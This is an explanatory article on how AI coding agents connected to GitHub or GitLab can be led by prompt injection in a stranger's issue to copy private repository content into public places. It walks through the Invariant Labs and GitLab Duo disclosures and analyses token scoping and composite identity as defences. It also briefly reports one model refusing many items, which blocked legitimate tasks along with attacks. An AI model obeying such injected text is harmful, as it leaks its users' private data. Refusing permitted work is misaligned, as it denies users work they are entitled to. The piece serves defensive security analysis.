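# Token scoping and trigger permissions for AI agents connected to code repositories

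## How an agent comes to leak a private repository through a public one

A code repository holds a software project's files and the history of every change to them. Platforms such as GitHub and GitLab host repositories and discussions about the code. An issue is a thread that reports a bug or requests a feature. A pull request asks the project to merge a proposed change. People can comment on both issues and pull requests. A repository can be public, which lets anyone read it, or private, which limits access to people its owner admits. Many companies and individual developers have both kinds under the same account.

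A repository-connected agent is an AI model with tools that read from, and often write to, code repositories. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, sort the agents on GitHub by their jobs. Triage agents label new issues and spot duplicates. Review agents comment on pull requests and sometimes approve them. CI agents run inside a project's automated builds (continuous integration), usually with a command line and often with access to the build's passwords. Coding agents read an issue and write the requested change. Some of these agents run unattended in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running scripts when something happens in a repository. Others run in a desktop application and respond to requests their user types.

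References to AI agents are common in workflow files, which tell GitHub Actions what to run. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found roughly 30,300 files with such references for Anthropic's Claude Code Action alone.

All of these agents read text that other people wrote, and on a public repository that can be anyone. If an agent can also read private repositories, a stranger's text may lead it to copy private material onto a page the stranger can read. We call this the cross-repository path.

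### Who may do what in a repository

A person's role in a GitHub repository determines what they can do there. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from least access to most: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. The first three matter most for agents.

| Role | What the holder may do |
|---|---|
| Read | View and copy the code, open issues, comment, submit reviews, send pull requests from a fork (a separate copy of the repository) |
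| Triage | All of the above, and apply labels, assign people, close or reopen anyone's issues and pull requests |
| Write | All of the above, and push code, merge pull requests, edit or delete other people's comments, run and change workflows |

A public repository gives any GitHub account nearly everything in the first row. The roles are good at stopping strangers from pushing code, but they don't stop a stranger's words from influencing somebody with more access. For years that hardly needed a rule, because the person with more access was a maintainer who could recognise an absurd request. But when an agent reads issues with a maintainer's access, text from an account with no role reaches a program that can act with write access.

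It also matters who writes a text and whose agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo point out that outsiders write issues and the maintainers' own agents read them, the reverse of a README, which maintainers write and visitors' agents read.

### What an MCP server does

A language model only produces text. To act on GitHub, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding program runs when the model outputs a call to them. A common way to supply tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP's architecture page describes three parts. The host is the application the user talks to, such as Claude Desktop. A client inside the host maintains the connection to one server. The server is the program that offers the tools and carries out the calls.

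In April 2025, GitHub released its own MCP server, a rewrite of Anthropic's, and illustrated a new function with the request "Show me my private repos" (GitHub, 2025). The server turns the model's tool calls into calls to GitHub's API. It uses a token, a string of characters that proves to GitHub which user a program is acting for and gives the program some or all of that user's rights. By June 2026 the server had well over a dozen groups of tools, and the README for that month's version lists those enabled by default, including the groups for repositories, issues and pull requests (GitHub, 2026). An agent using the default configuration can therefore read a stranger's issue, read a file in a private repository and open a pull request in a public one, provided the user's token allows all three.

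The protocol is designed to keep the full conversation with the host and send each server only what it needs for its own work. GitHub's server receives a call to read a file and, some time later, a call to open a pull request. It does not receive the user's original request or the model's reasoning between the two calls.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and a carelessly written site runs it.

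*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 piece by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is natural but dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's issue as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Marking the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight helps, but neither guarantees protection.

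Some evidence suggests that agents obey instructions planted in tool output because the model mistakes them for the user's. Chat models receive text in sections labelled by source, such as the user or a tool, and developers train them to obey the user and treat tool output as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. They put the same passages under every label so that the classifiers could not rely on wording. When text sounded like a user but carried the tool label, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

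An issue on GitHub reaches the agent as tool output. If it sounds enough like the maintainer, the label may not count for much.

### The disclosure of May 2025

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published a working example, *GitHub MCP Exploited*. It assumes an ordinary set-up in which a user has a private repository and a public one, where anyone may file an issue, and has connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's MCP server. The attacker, who needs only a GitHub account, files an issue containing a prompt injection in the public repository and waits for the agent to read it.

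In the demonstration, the user asked Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, to look at the open issues in the public repository of a Pac-Man game. When the agent reached the planted issue, it read from the user's private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow". According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, even users who keep the prompts tire of checking them.

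The researchers correctly said that the server's code had no flaw. It carried out calls that the user's token permitted, and heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that it reached the private data because it works on the user's account. The researchers concluded from this that GitHub could not solve the problem alone with a patch, and they proposed limits around the agent, such as one repository per session. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a server can also withhold a tool, as GitHub's does in its read-only setting.

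The path also appears in more than one product. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described it again in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer GitHub system for running agents.

### The three conditions

Willison calls the general form of the problem the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data, whatever the tools are and whoever made them. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, an earlier note on the Invariant case, Willison said he had expected trouble from people who combined several MCP servers, one with the private data and another with the hostile text. GitHub's server supplied all three elements on its own.

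For repositories the three ingredients can be stated more exactly, and an example helps. Suppose an organisation has a public repository called `app` and two private ones, `billing` and `keys`. Strangers file bug reports in `app`. A maintainer who can read all three repositories runs an agent with the maintainer's own token. An outsider, for this purpose, is anyone who may not read the private repository in question. For a given run of the agent, let

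- **U** be the set of places the agent reads where an outsider can write,
- **R** be the set of private repositories the agent can read,
- **W** be the set of places the agent can write to where an outsider can read.

In the example, U contains the issues, comments and outside pull requests of `app`. R contains `billing` and `keys`. W contains the issues, comments and pull requests of `app` again, as places to post.

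A leak needs a place *u* in U where the instruction comes in, a repository *r* in R that supplies the content, and a place *w* in W where the content comes out. The number of possible routes (*u*, *r*, *w*) is |U| × |R| × |W|, which here is 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. If the organisation removes `keys` from the agent's token, 9 routes remain. If it also removes `billing`, none do. Emptying any one of the sets removes every route, but merely shrinking all three leaves at least one.

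Emptying each set has a different drawback. If U is empty, the agent can still read `billing` and post in `app`, and it may make mistakes, but no outsider can direct it. It also can't help with strangers' bug reports, which are most of the work for many public projects. If R is empty, the agent may follow an attacker's instructions exactly and still have nothing private to leak, but it can't use `billing` to answer a question about `app`. If W is empty, the agent can read anything, but a person has to do the posting.

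The write has to come last, but the two reads can come in either order. An agent that opened `billing` in the morning for a good reason, and still has its contents in its working text when it reads a hostile issue in the afternoon, is as exposed as the agent in Invariant's demonstration. A rule that blocks private reads only after the agent has seen a stranger's text would miss this case.

The sets are also easy to miscount, especially W. Willison notes that a tool can carry data out by making any web request, loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click. On GitHub, W also includes the record of a workflow run, because anyone with the read role can view it. U can include more than issues and comments. Isbarov and colleagues tested workflows in which an agent reviews a pull request from an outsider. The outsider could add a configuration file to the proposed change, of the kind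 that agents load at the start as project instructions, and the agent loaded it before beginning the review.

### Closing the path and narrowing it

Controls differ in how much they depend on the model's good behaviour. A control **closes** the path if no permitted sequence of calls can complete it, even when the model obeys the attacker. Otherwise the control **narrows** the path. A token that can't reach any private repository closes the path, as long as the agent has no other way in. A filter that catches most injections narrows it, and so does a confirmation prompt, because a tired user can approve the call that leaks the data. A control can also close the path from one repository but not another. Removing `keys` from the token's scope closes the path from `keys` but doesn't affect the path from `billing`.

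The test assumes the model will follow an attacker's instructions, in line with David C's advice. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its own. He recommends assessing the harm as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and relying on safeguards outside the model that work the same way every time.

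Models have become much harder to fool. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents and found 43 attacks, which they replayed against five current models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast one, complied with 8 of the 43 (19%). The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

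These results make a leak on any given day less likely, but they don't show that the path is closed. A stranger can file more than fifteen issues. The replay used the attacks unchanged and gave each model a single response, while a determined attacker would rewrite after every failure. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were also still online and intact, where any agent could read them, including any that ran on a cheaper model. Small, fast models are the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue, so the weak result in the replay matters most for triage.

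Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer on 22 of the 43 items, which stopped the attack but also the legitimate task. The model's ability to spot a suspicious request helps less with the planted configuration file, because the agent receives the file as instructions from the project itself.

Narrowing still has value. Nakibly and Babo counted about one attack in 3.3 million items, and they sort the attacks into stealing an agent's secrets, hijacking it for unrelated tasks and forging its verdicts, with no category for copying a private repository. An organisation whose `billing` repository holds nothing very sensitive might reasonably accept a small remaining chance of a leak. The count is a lower bound, though, because the search covered only text that GitHub hides from human readers. Invariant's injection was visible in its issue, so a search of this kind would have missed it.

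## Limiting which repositories a GitHub token can reach

An agent can leak only the private repositories it can read. GitHub's API checks the token sent with each request for a file and refuses if the token doesn't cover the repository, regardless of why the model made the request. Limiting the token is therefore the most direct way to empty R, the set of private repositories the agent can read. How easy this is depends on the kind of credential, and some kinds can't be limited to chosen repositories.

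### The credentials an agent may hold

A user generates a personal access token in their GitHub settings and gives it to a program in place of a password. GitHub calls the original version "classic". The owner of a classic token chooses its scopes, which are broad categories of access, but cannot limit it to particular repositories. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines the `repo` scope as full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a classic token reaches everything in the user's personal account and everything they can access in their organisations.

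A fine-grained token covers repositories that belong to one user or organisation. Its creator chooses either all of those repositories or particular ones, then sets separate permissions for issues, code, pull requests and so on. The version GitHub (2022) introduced had over 50 permissions, and a user could create a token that could read issues but not code. By default, one of an organisation's owners must approve any fine-grained token that covers its repositories.

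Users of GitHub's hosted MCP server usually don't create a token themselves, because one-click OAuth sign-in is the default. According to Glama's *GitHub Remote MCP Integration Guide for MCP Host Authors*, the host application opens a GitHub page in the browser, the user approves, and GitHub issues a token that the host attaches to its requests. How far that token reaches depends on which of two ways the host's developer used to register the application with GitHub.

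If the developer registered an OAuth app, the user approves the same broad scopes that classic tokens use, so `repo` covers every private repository the user can access, except where an organisation blocks the app. GitHub says scopes can't make access to source code read-only. If the developer registered a GitHub App, its access is limited to the repositories chosen at installation. MintMCP, a company that connects organisations to MCP servers, tells customers that this selection limits what every tool call can reach.

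A GitHub App can also act without a user. It then uses an installation token, which covers the repositories on which the app is installed. GitHub notes that organisation owners can change that selection later. The program requesting the token can limit it to specific repositories by listing up to 500 names. According to GitHub's *Generación de un token de acceso de instalación para una aplicación*, without such a list the token covers the whole installation.

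`GITHUB_TOKEN` is the installation token that GitHub Actions creates at the start of each job. GitHub automatically limits its permissions to the repository containing the workflow.

The table puts these side by side, with lifetimes from GitHub's reference list of credentials.

| Credential | Who chooses the repositories | How long it lasts | Can it reach a second private repository? |
|---|---|---|---|
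| Classic token with `repo` | Nobody | No required expiry | Yes, any the user can access |
| Fine-grained token | The user, within one owner's repositories | Up to a year, or no expiry | If the user includes it |
| OAuth sign-in, OAuth app | Nobody (organisations can block the app) | Long-lived | Yes, any the user can access |
| OAuth sign-in, GitHub App | Whoever installs the app | 8 hours, renewable | If the installation includes it |
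| Installation token | Whoever installs the app; the program can ask for fewer | 1 hour | If the installation includes it |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Nobody; always the workflow's own repository | The job, at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines | No |

A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it offers less protection on the cross-repository path. There, the agent itself uses the token while it is valid, and one hour is enough time to read a file and open a pull request.

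### The same request under each credential

Suppose the maintainer in the running example can read eight private repositories: `billing`, `keys`, two in a personal account and four at a second organisation. They ask an agent to go through the open issues in `app`, which is public, and one of the issues contains a prompt injection. How many of the private repositories does this request put at risk?

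| Credential | Private repositories exposed | Routes out through `app` |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token with `repo` | 8 | 72 |
| OAuth app with `repo`, allowed by both organisations | 8 | 72 |
| Fine-grained token for all of the first organisation's repositories | 2 | 18 |
| Installation token, app installed on all three repositories | 2 | 18 |
| Fine-grained token for `app` and `billing` | 1 | 9 |
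| Fine-grained token for `app` | 0 | 0 |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` of a workflow in `app` | 0 | 0 |

Each private repository adds nine routes, counted as before, if the token may write to issues and pull requests. The count of 72 is too low for the classic token, which can also write to public repositories that the maintainer doesn't own. An attacker could therefore inject instructions for the agent to post the stolen text in their own repository. A fine-grained token can only read such repositories.

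If the token covers only `app`, the attack fails at its second step. The agent reads the planted issue and obeys it, but the API refuses its request for a file in `billing`. Trying `keys`, other file names or a different tool also fails. The agent may still post something foolish in `app`, but it has no private content to include, provided the session holds no other credential and nobody has pasted private material into it.

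With the token for `app` and `billing`, the same request for a file in `billing` succeeds, and the agent can post the contents in a comment on `app`. Reducing the routes from 72 to 9 fully protects seven repositories but leaves `billing` as exposed as before.

A user can also keep a classic token out of private repositories by choosing the scope `public_repo` instead of `repo`. The token can still write to every public repository the user can write to. However, GitHub lists `repo` as the required scope for many of the MCP server's tools, including those that read workflow runs, so an agent with the narrower scope may lack tools it needs.

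Even a fine-grained token for a single repository grants read access to every public repository on GitHub, so none of these tokens keeps hostile text away from the agent.

### Where a limited token still leaves the path open

A fine-grained token can still be broad. If the user selects "All repositories", it covers every repository the chosen owner has, including `billing` and `keys` in the example. Because each token is limited to one owner, it still can't reach the two personal repositories or the four at the second organisation. But an attacker could use it to reach as much of the first organisation's code as with a classic token. GitHub's instructions for giving agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows more access list both "All repositories" and the option to select specific ones.

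Two narrowly scoped tokens can still allow a leak when one session holds both. Suppose the maintainer connects one MCP server with a token for `app` and another with a token for `billing`. The `billing` token lets the agent read `billing` and, because every fine-grained token can read public repositories, strangers' issues in `app`. It doesn't let the agent post in `app`, but the other token does. The results from both servers enter the same conversation, so the model can copy text from one to the other. For the purposes of a leak, the session can reach everything that any of its credentials can reach.

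GitHub's README for the MCP server recommends different tokens for different projects, which is good advice if the user also runs the projects in different sessions. A narrow token in the MCP configuration does not restrict other credentials the agent can use, including ones the user has forgotten about. An agent with a command line may be able to use GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, under whatever login the user gave it. *GitHub Tokens for GitHub CLI* (Suominen, 2026) lists the browser login for `gh` as having full access and no expiry.

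A third case involves secrets, which are encrypted values that maintainers store in the public repository's settings for workflows to use. Strangers can't view them. By default, an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows can read the current repository and public ones. To let it read another private repository, the maintainer creates a token and saves it as a secret. Once a maintainer does this in `app` with a token for `billing`, a workflow that starts from strangers' issues can use that token to read `billing`, even though `GITHUB_TOKEN` is as narrow as before.

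This arrangement can be hard to spot because GitHub Agentic Workflows recognises one secret by its name, `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`, and uses it even if the workflow file never mentions it. A colleague reviewing the file could reasonably conclude that the agent can access only `app`. A separate setting restricts which repositories the agent's tools accept, but if the maintainer leaves it out, the tools accept every repository the token covers.

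The risk of a leak also depends on which repository the workflow runs in. An agent that runs in `billing` with the default `GITHUB_TOKEN` can read both `billing` and strangers' issues in `app`. But the token can write only to `billing`, which outsiders can't read, so the agent can't leak data to them through GitHub. The maintainer would still have to check for other ways data could get out, such as web requests.

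Finally, an organisation's owners can block classic tokens from its private resources, and the owners of an enterprise, an account that groups several organisations, can impose the same rule on all of them. In the example, if the first organisation blocks classic tokens, the maintainer's token loses access to `billing` and `keys`, and the number of exposed repositories falls from eight to six. The block protects only that organisation, so the two personal repositories and the four at the second organisation are still exposed. The token also still gives read access to `app`, where the injection is, and still allows the stolen text to be posted in any of the maintainer's own public repositories.

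Banning classic tokens still leaves gaps. The maintainer can sign in through an OAuth app unless the organisation restricts those too, and can also request a fine-grained token for all repositories. An owner would normally have to approve that token, but owners' own tokens need no approval, and owners tend to have the broadest access.

### What existed before the disclosure and what followed it

The token controls that can close the path predate Invariant Labs' disclosure of 26 May 2025. GitHub released fine-grained tokens as a public beta in October 2022, and the same release let organisation owners review them and block classic tokens. In October 2024, GitHub (2024) began a preview of limits on token lifetimes. Administrators could set a maximum of 1 to 366 days separately for fine-grained and classic tokens, so they could discourage classic tokens with a very short limit. On 18 March 2025,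 GitHub (2025) made fine-grained tokens generally available and enabled them for every organisation that hadn't turned them off.

GitHub (2025) opened a preview of its hosted MCP server on 12 June, 17 days after Invariant's disclosure. GitHub had probably planned the server earlier, because 17 days is a short time to build a hosted service and the announcement doesn't mention Invariant's work. GitHub recommended OAuth partly as a way to avoid tokens with too many privileges. OAuth scopes can keep an agent from managing an organisation's membership, for example, but the `repo` scope doesn't distinguish between repositories such as `app` and `billing`.

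In August 2025 GitHub added a check that looks for passwords and keys in the agent's tool calls and blocks them. GitHub acknowledged that the check doesn't stop leaks of other data. For example, it doesn't look for information like the salary and the plan to move abroad that the agent published in Invariant's demonstration. GitHub also advised users to give tokens the fewest privileges they need.

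By the time GitHub (2025) released the hosted server for general use in September, it had added short-lived credentials that renew automatically. It also gave organisations a single policy for MCP access across the products of Copilot, its AI assistant. Organisations can use this policy to block MCP servers from Copilot entirely, which is a broader restriction than choosing repositories.

In January 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced scope filtering in its MCP server. If the token is a classic one, the server looks up its scopes at startup and hides the tools that need scopes the token lacks. GitHub's stated purpose is to reduce clutter and prevent errors. The filtering adds little security, because the API would have refused those calls anyway, and a classic token with `repo` still reaches the same eight repositories as before. For fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool and leaves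 enforcement to the API.

With OAuth, when a tool needs a scope that the user hasn't approved, the server can request it. This lets people begin with little access and add more only when a task requires it. But access can also grow in the middle of a session, after the agent has read a stranger's issue. An injected instruction could lead the agent to call a tool that triggers the request, and a user who is busy with something else might well approve it.

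The latest change helps organisations respond after an incident. On 18 August 2026, according to Private DevOps, GitHub began letting organisation administrators revoke one type of credential at a time, such as personal access tokens, without also cutting off the person's SSH keys and app sign-ins. This makes a response less disruptive, and perhaps quicker for that reason, but it can't retract a file that the agent has already posted in public.

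None of the changes after May 2025 narrowed the `repo` scope or added a choice of repositories to it.

### Whether users should have scoped their tokens all along

This history supports an argument that the disclosure showed a mistake by users more than a gap in the product. Anyone could have created a fine-grained token for one repository in 2022. If the user in Invariant's demonstration had given the agent a token for the Pac-Man game alone, the injection could not have leaked anything. GitHub already recommended fine-grained tokens wherever they worked, and millions of people had used them by March 2025.

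GitHub made broad access the easy choice. The token security section of its MCP server's README advises users to grant only necessary permissions, but the first item under "Minimum scopes" is `repo`. A user who follows this advice ends up with a token for every private repository they can access. One-click sign-in through an OAuth app gives the same broad access, and the user can't choose to include the `app` repository and leave out `billing`.

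Organisations' default settings also make it easier to use a broad token than a narrow one. According to GitHub's *Como configurar uma política de token de acesso pessoal para a organização*, both types of token are allowed by default, but a fine-grained token needs an owner's approval. A developer can create a classic token and use it at once. The default maximum lifetime of 366 days also applies only to fine-grained tokens.

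Some people can't use a fine-grained token for their work. Fine-grained tokens don't work for outside collaborators, who have access to a particular repository without being members of the organisation that owns it. The tokens also can't write to public repositories where the user isn't a member, and one token can't cover two organisations. Much open-source work happens under these conditions. For `gh`, Suominen describes the classic token as having "Zero compatibility surprises" and lists `repo` as part of the minimum for full use. That is one user's judgement, but it shows why somebody who understands the difference might still choose the broader classic token.

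Invariant Labs recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need, but said token permissions are often too rigid for an agent's work. The company was promoting its own product as the alternative, so it had a reason to stress this drawback. But the drawback is real, because a user must choose which repositories the token can reach before the session starts, and part of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to plan which files it will need.

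The first argument is right about what the controls could do, but the reply is a better guide to users' likely behavior. It is harder to establish how many agents run on broad tokens. GitHub's figure of millions of users for fine-grained tokens includes every kind of program, and GitHub gives no matching figure for classic tokens alongside it.

GitHub's newer agents, by contrast, have narrow access by default. Copilot cloud agent, which works on tasks on GitHub's own machines, connects to the MCP server with a token that can only read the current repository, according to GitHub. Agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows start with no access to other private repositories. Users have to broaden access deliberately in both cases, and some organisations will want to. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* promotes workflows that check code quality across hundreds of repositories or gather their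 issues in one place. It recommends GitHub Apps for this because their tokens renew automatically and allow finer limits. If those repositories are private, though, the agent still needs a credential that reaches them, and even a one-hour token for hundreds of private repositories could let data leak from any of them.

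## GitLab's composite identity and its limits

Under GitLab's composite identity, each run of an agent gets a token tied to both the agent's own account and the person who asked for the work. A request succeeds only if both have access. On GitHub, by contrast, the reach of an agent's token depends mostly on choices somebody made when creating the token or installing an app.

Some of GitLab's vocabulary differs from GitHub's. A project holds a repository and its issues, and a merge request is the equivalent of GitHub's pull request. Projects belong to groups, and the outermost group, called the top-level group, is roughly equivalent to a GitHub organisation. The Developer role is close to GitHub's write role, with Maintainer and Owner above it. A flow is one or more agents set up for a job, such as reviewing a merge request or turning an issue into code. Flows started on GitLab's website run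 on runners, the machines that also run a project's automated builds.

### How one token carries two identities

GitLab's *Composite identity* and the company's developer documentation, GitLab's *Composite Identity*, together describe the following steps.

1. Somebody turns on a flow. GitLab creates a service account for it, which is a user account that no person signs in to, and adds that account to the chosen projects with the Developer role.
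2. A person starts the flow, for example by mentioning the service account in a comment.
3. GitLab creates a token that belongs to the service account but also lists the person's user number among its scopes, as in `user:123`.
4. The flow sends the token with each request. GitLab checks the service account's access and the person's access, and refuses the request if either falls short.

A flow can access only the projects that its service account has joined and that the human who started it can also access. GitLab combines roles similarly, so when a Maintainer starts a flow whose service account is a Developer, the flow acts as a Developer.

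### The running example on GitLab

Suppose `app`, `billing` and `keys` are in one top-level group, and `app` is again the only public one. The maintainer can read all three, plus the six private repositories elsewhere. The maintainer asks a flow to work on a stranger's issue in `app`, and the issue contains a prompt injection.

In the first case, GitLab builds and maintains the flow. GitLab's *Foundational flows* explains that turning one on adds its service account to every project in the group that has foundational flows enabled. If that includes all three projects, A and H both contain `billing` and `keys`, so the flow can read either one and post what it finds to `app`. Composite identity doesn't prevent this, though it does protect the six repositories elsewhere, which the service account never joined.

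In the second case, the maintainer turns on a custom flow in `app` only, so the service account belongs only to that project. GitLab refuses the flow's request for a file in `billing`, even though the maintainer could open the same file in a browser. The run can't read either private project unless it has another credential that reaches them. The maintainer also needs to check the run's CI job token, because its permissions differ from those of the composite token.

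The table adds two variations and counts routes as before.

| Who starts the flow | Projects the service account has joined | Private projects exposed | Routes out through `app` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer who can read all three | All three | 2 | 18 |
| Maintainer who can read all three | `app` and `billing` | 1 | 9 |
| Maintainer who can read all three | `app` | 0 | 0 |
| Developer who can read only `app` | All three | 0 | 0 |

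The run in the last row is safe because of who started it. A team can't rely on that, since the maintainer may start the next run in the same issue.

The situation in the second row can easily arise by accident. A flow has one service account for the whole top-level group. If the maintainer of `billing` turns on the same flow for that project, the account joins `billing`, and from then on runs in `app` can read `billing` too, even though nobody has changed a setting in `app`. According to GitLab's *Custom flows*, a group's maintainer or owner can also turn on a flow for all projects at once, including projects created later. Sharing another group with the top-level group also extends the account's access.

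Turning off a foundational flow in `billing` may not undo this, because GitLab warns that the service account might remain a member. The member list of `billing` is the reliable place to check. A team that wants the same custom flow in both places could duplicate it under another name, which should give each copy its own account.

### Who can start a flow and whose text it reads

A person starts a custom flow by mentioning its service account, assigning it to an issue or merge request, or requesting a review from it. GitLab requires at least the Developer role to do this, and the Maintainer or Owner role to turn the flow on. GitLab's *Developer Flow*, which covers the foundational flow that writes code, lists the same minimum role for users. GitLab's *Draft* of a change to this permission proposed letting administrators choose a different minimum role, but the current instructions still require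 at least Developer.

Maintainers can also set up rules that start a flow automatically when somebody creates an issue or merge request. GitLab now calls these rules automations, but they used to be called triggers. GitLab's *Triggers* states that a human must perform the action, so bots and other flows normally can't start a run. It doesn't specify which role the person creating the issue must have, so it is unclear whether a stranger's new issue in `app` would start such a flow. If it did, the stranger would presumably be the human in the composite identity, and the flow couldn't read `billing`, because the stranger can't.

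A flow can read text written by people who aren't allowed to start it. When somebody mentions the service account, the flow receives that person's comment. For other events, it receives the address of the issue, merge request or project and can open it. The Developer Flow works from the surrounding issue, merge request or discussion, and in a public project strangers can write in all three. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists issues, comments and merge request descriptions among places where attackers plant instructions.

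GitLab's documentation for flows does not describe an author filter, which would remove text based on who wrote or approved it. GitLab says its agent platform "isolates untrusted content", but does not explain there how the isolation works. GitLab also scans for prompt injection, but by default on GitLab.com the scanner logs a detected attempt and lets the request continue. A group owner can set the scanner to block these requests instead, but this only stops attacks that the scanner recognises.

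### The GitLab Duo disclosure and the fix

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, describes a leak from GitLab's assistant, Duo Chat, similar to the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated four days later. It reports that Duo followed instructions hidden in source code, commit messages, and the descriptions and comments of issues and merge requests. Duo could see everything its user could. In Legit Security's demonstration, the victim asked an ordinary question about a file in a public project. Duo fetched code from a private merge request, and the victim's browser sent that code to the attacker's server while displaying Duo's reply.

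Legit Security had told GitLab about the problem on 12 February. GitLab's patch stopped replies from loading content from outside domains. Legit Security wrote that GitLab had also fixed the prompt injection, but the patch it describes only changes how replies are displayed. Willison, in a post also titled *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, likewise describes GitLab restricting the domains that links and images may use. Neither account mentions any change to what Duo could read. The fix removed the attacker's server from W, the places where private content can come out, but left the private projects in R.

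In a second report, *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request*, rogerace (2025) told GitLab on 1 June that anyone's comment on a merge request could influence a later Duo review. The attacker hid an instruction in a comment, and an authorised user then asked for a review. Duo's review, posted in a public project, included the title of a confidential issue. The leak didn't depend on how a browser displayed the reply, so GitLab's patch for Legit Security's finding didn't address it.

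GitLab (2025) released a fix on 12 November, more than five months later, and rated the flaw 3.5 out of 10 for severity. It did not explain in the release notes how the fix works. The confidential issue in this test belonged to the same public project as the merge request, so restricting a service account to `app` would not have protected it. GitLab lets a public project contain issues that only some members can read.

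GitLab (2025) announced composite identity on 29 January for an integration with Amazon's coding agent, two weeks before Legit Security contacted the company, so it wasn't a response to either report. GitLab later used it for flows, but Agentic Chat, the current chat assistant, still acts with the user's own access. GitLab acknowledges that all three conditions of Willison's trifecta are present in Chat unless somebody restricts its tools. The main protection is that users must approve each write to GitLab, which makes an attack harder but still possible. Chat can also start the Developer Flow as a separate session, where those approvals don't apply.

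### Whom the intersection rule protects

Composite identity works well against users who try to read restricted code through an agent. Suppose a service account can read `billing` and acts on requests from anyone who mentions it. A developer with access only to `app` could learn what is in `billing` by asking for a summary. With composite identity, the request fails because the developer lacks access to `billing`, whatever they write and however the model responds. In general, the person who starts a flow should gain no access through it, which is an advantage over a shared bot account with a broad token.

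In the cross-repository attack, a stranger writes the malicious issue, but GitLab checks the permissions of the service account and the maintainer who started the run. Both checks pass because the maintainer is entitled to read `billing`. As in Invariant's demonstration, the attacker exploits the victim's own access. Protection against this kind of attack therefore depends almost entirely on which projects the service account belongs to. The check on the maintainer helps only when the maintainer happens to have little access.

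Much therefore depends on which human GitLab puts in the token. GitLab's *DAP reviewer assignment*, a planning issue, compares two ways of starting a flow that recommends reviewers. One uses the merge request's author as the human, and the other uses whoever marks the merge request as ready. If an outsider opened the merge request, the first way gives the flow only the outsider's access, which is safe, but the flow can't assign reviewers and fails without showing an error. The second way often uses a maintainer, so the flow works but can also reach more private material. The engineers discuss whether the flow works and don't mention prompt injection.

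The promise that nobody gains access through the agent has also had exceptions. On 27 May 2026, GitLab fixed a flaw, rated 8.2 out of 10 for severity, that under certain conditions let a user run some flows under another user's identity (GitLab, 2026). In the example, a developer restricted to `app` might have started a flow as the maintainer and reached `billing`. The human half of the check would have passed because GitLab would have checked the maintainer's access instead of the developer's.

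Another exception, which doesn't depend on a bug, involves `agent-config.yml`, an optional project file whose commands prepare the runner before a flow begins. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* warns that these commands run with the credentials of whoever starts the flow, and outside the sandbox that confines the agent. A developer who can change that file in `app` could add a command that copies the maintainer's composite token when the maintainer next starts a flow. GitLab recommends requiring trusted reviewers to approve changes to the file. A stranger can't normally change it directly, so the risk comes mainly from insiders or stolen developer accounts.

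Scheduled flows have no human user in their identity, because nobody starts them. GitLab creates a separate service account for each schedule and adds it to the project, so that account's access is the only limit on the run. That access can be narrower than in a maintainer's run with a widely shared account, provided nobody adds the scheduled account to `billing`. A weekly summary of old issues in `app` would still read strangers' text, and nobody would be present to notice an odd result.

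### Does GitLab's design break the trifecta for flows?

GitLab says that sandboxing, restricted scope and limited tools break the lethal trifecta for flows on its runners. By default, the sandbox gives a flow network access only to the GitLab instance. This blocks an important route for leaking data, since an injected instruction can't simply send `billing` to an attacker's website. GitLab also limits a flow's API writes to the top-level group.

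But `app` is in that group, and outsiders can read it. The stranger's issue, the private code and the public comment thread are all within the permitted area. GitLab's own examples include an attack in which a flow posts a build token in a comment on a public merge request. That flow could also post a file if its account and tools can access one. The claim holds for some groups and sets of tools, but not for the first case in the running example.

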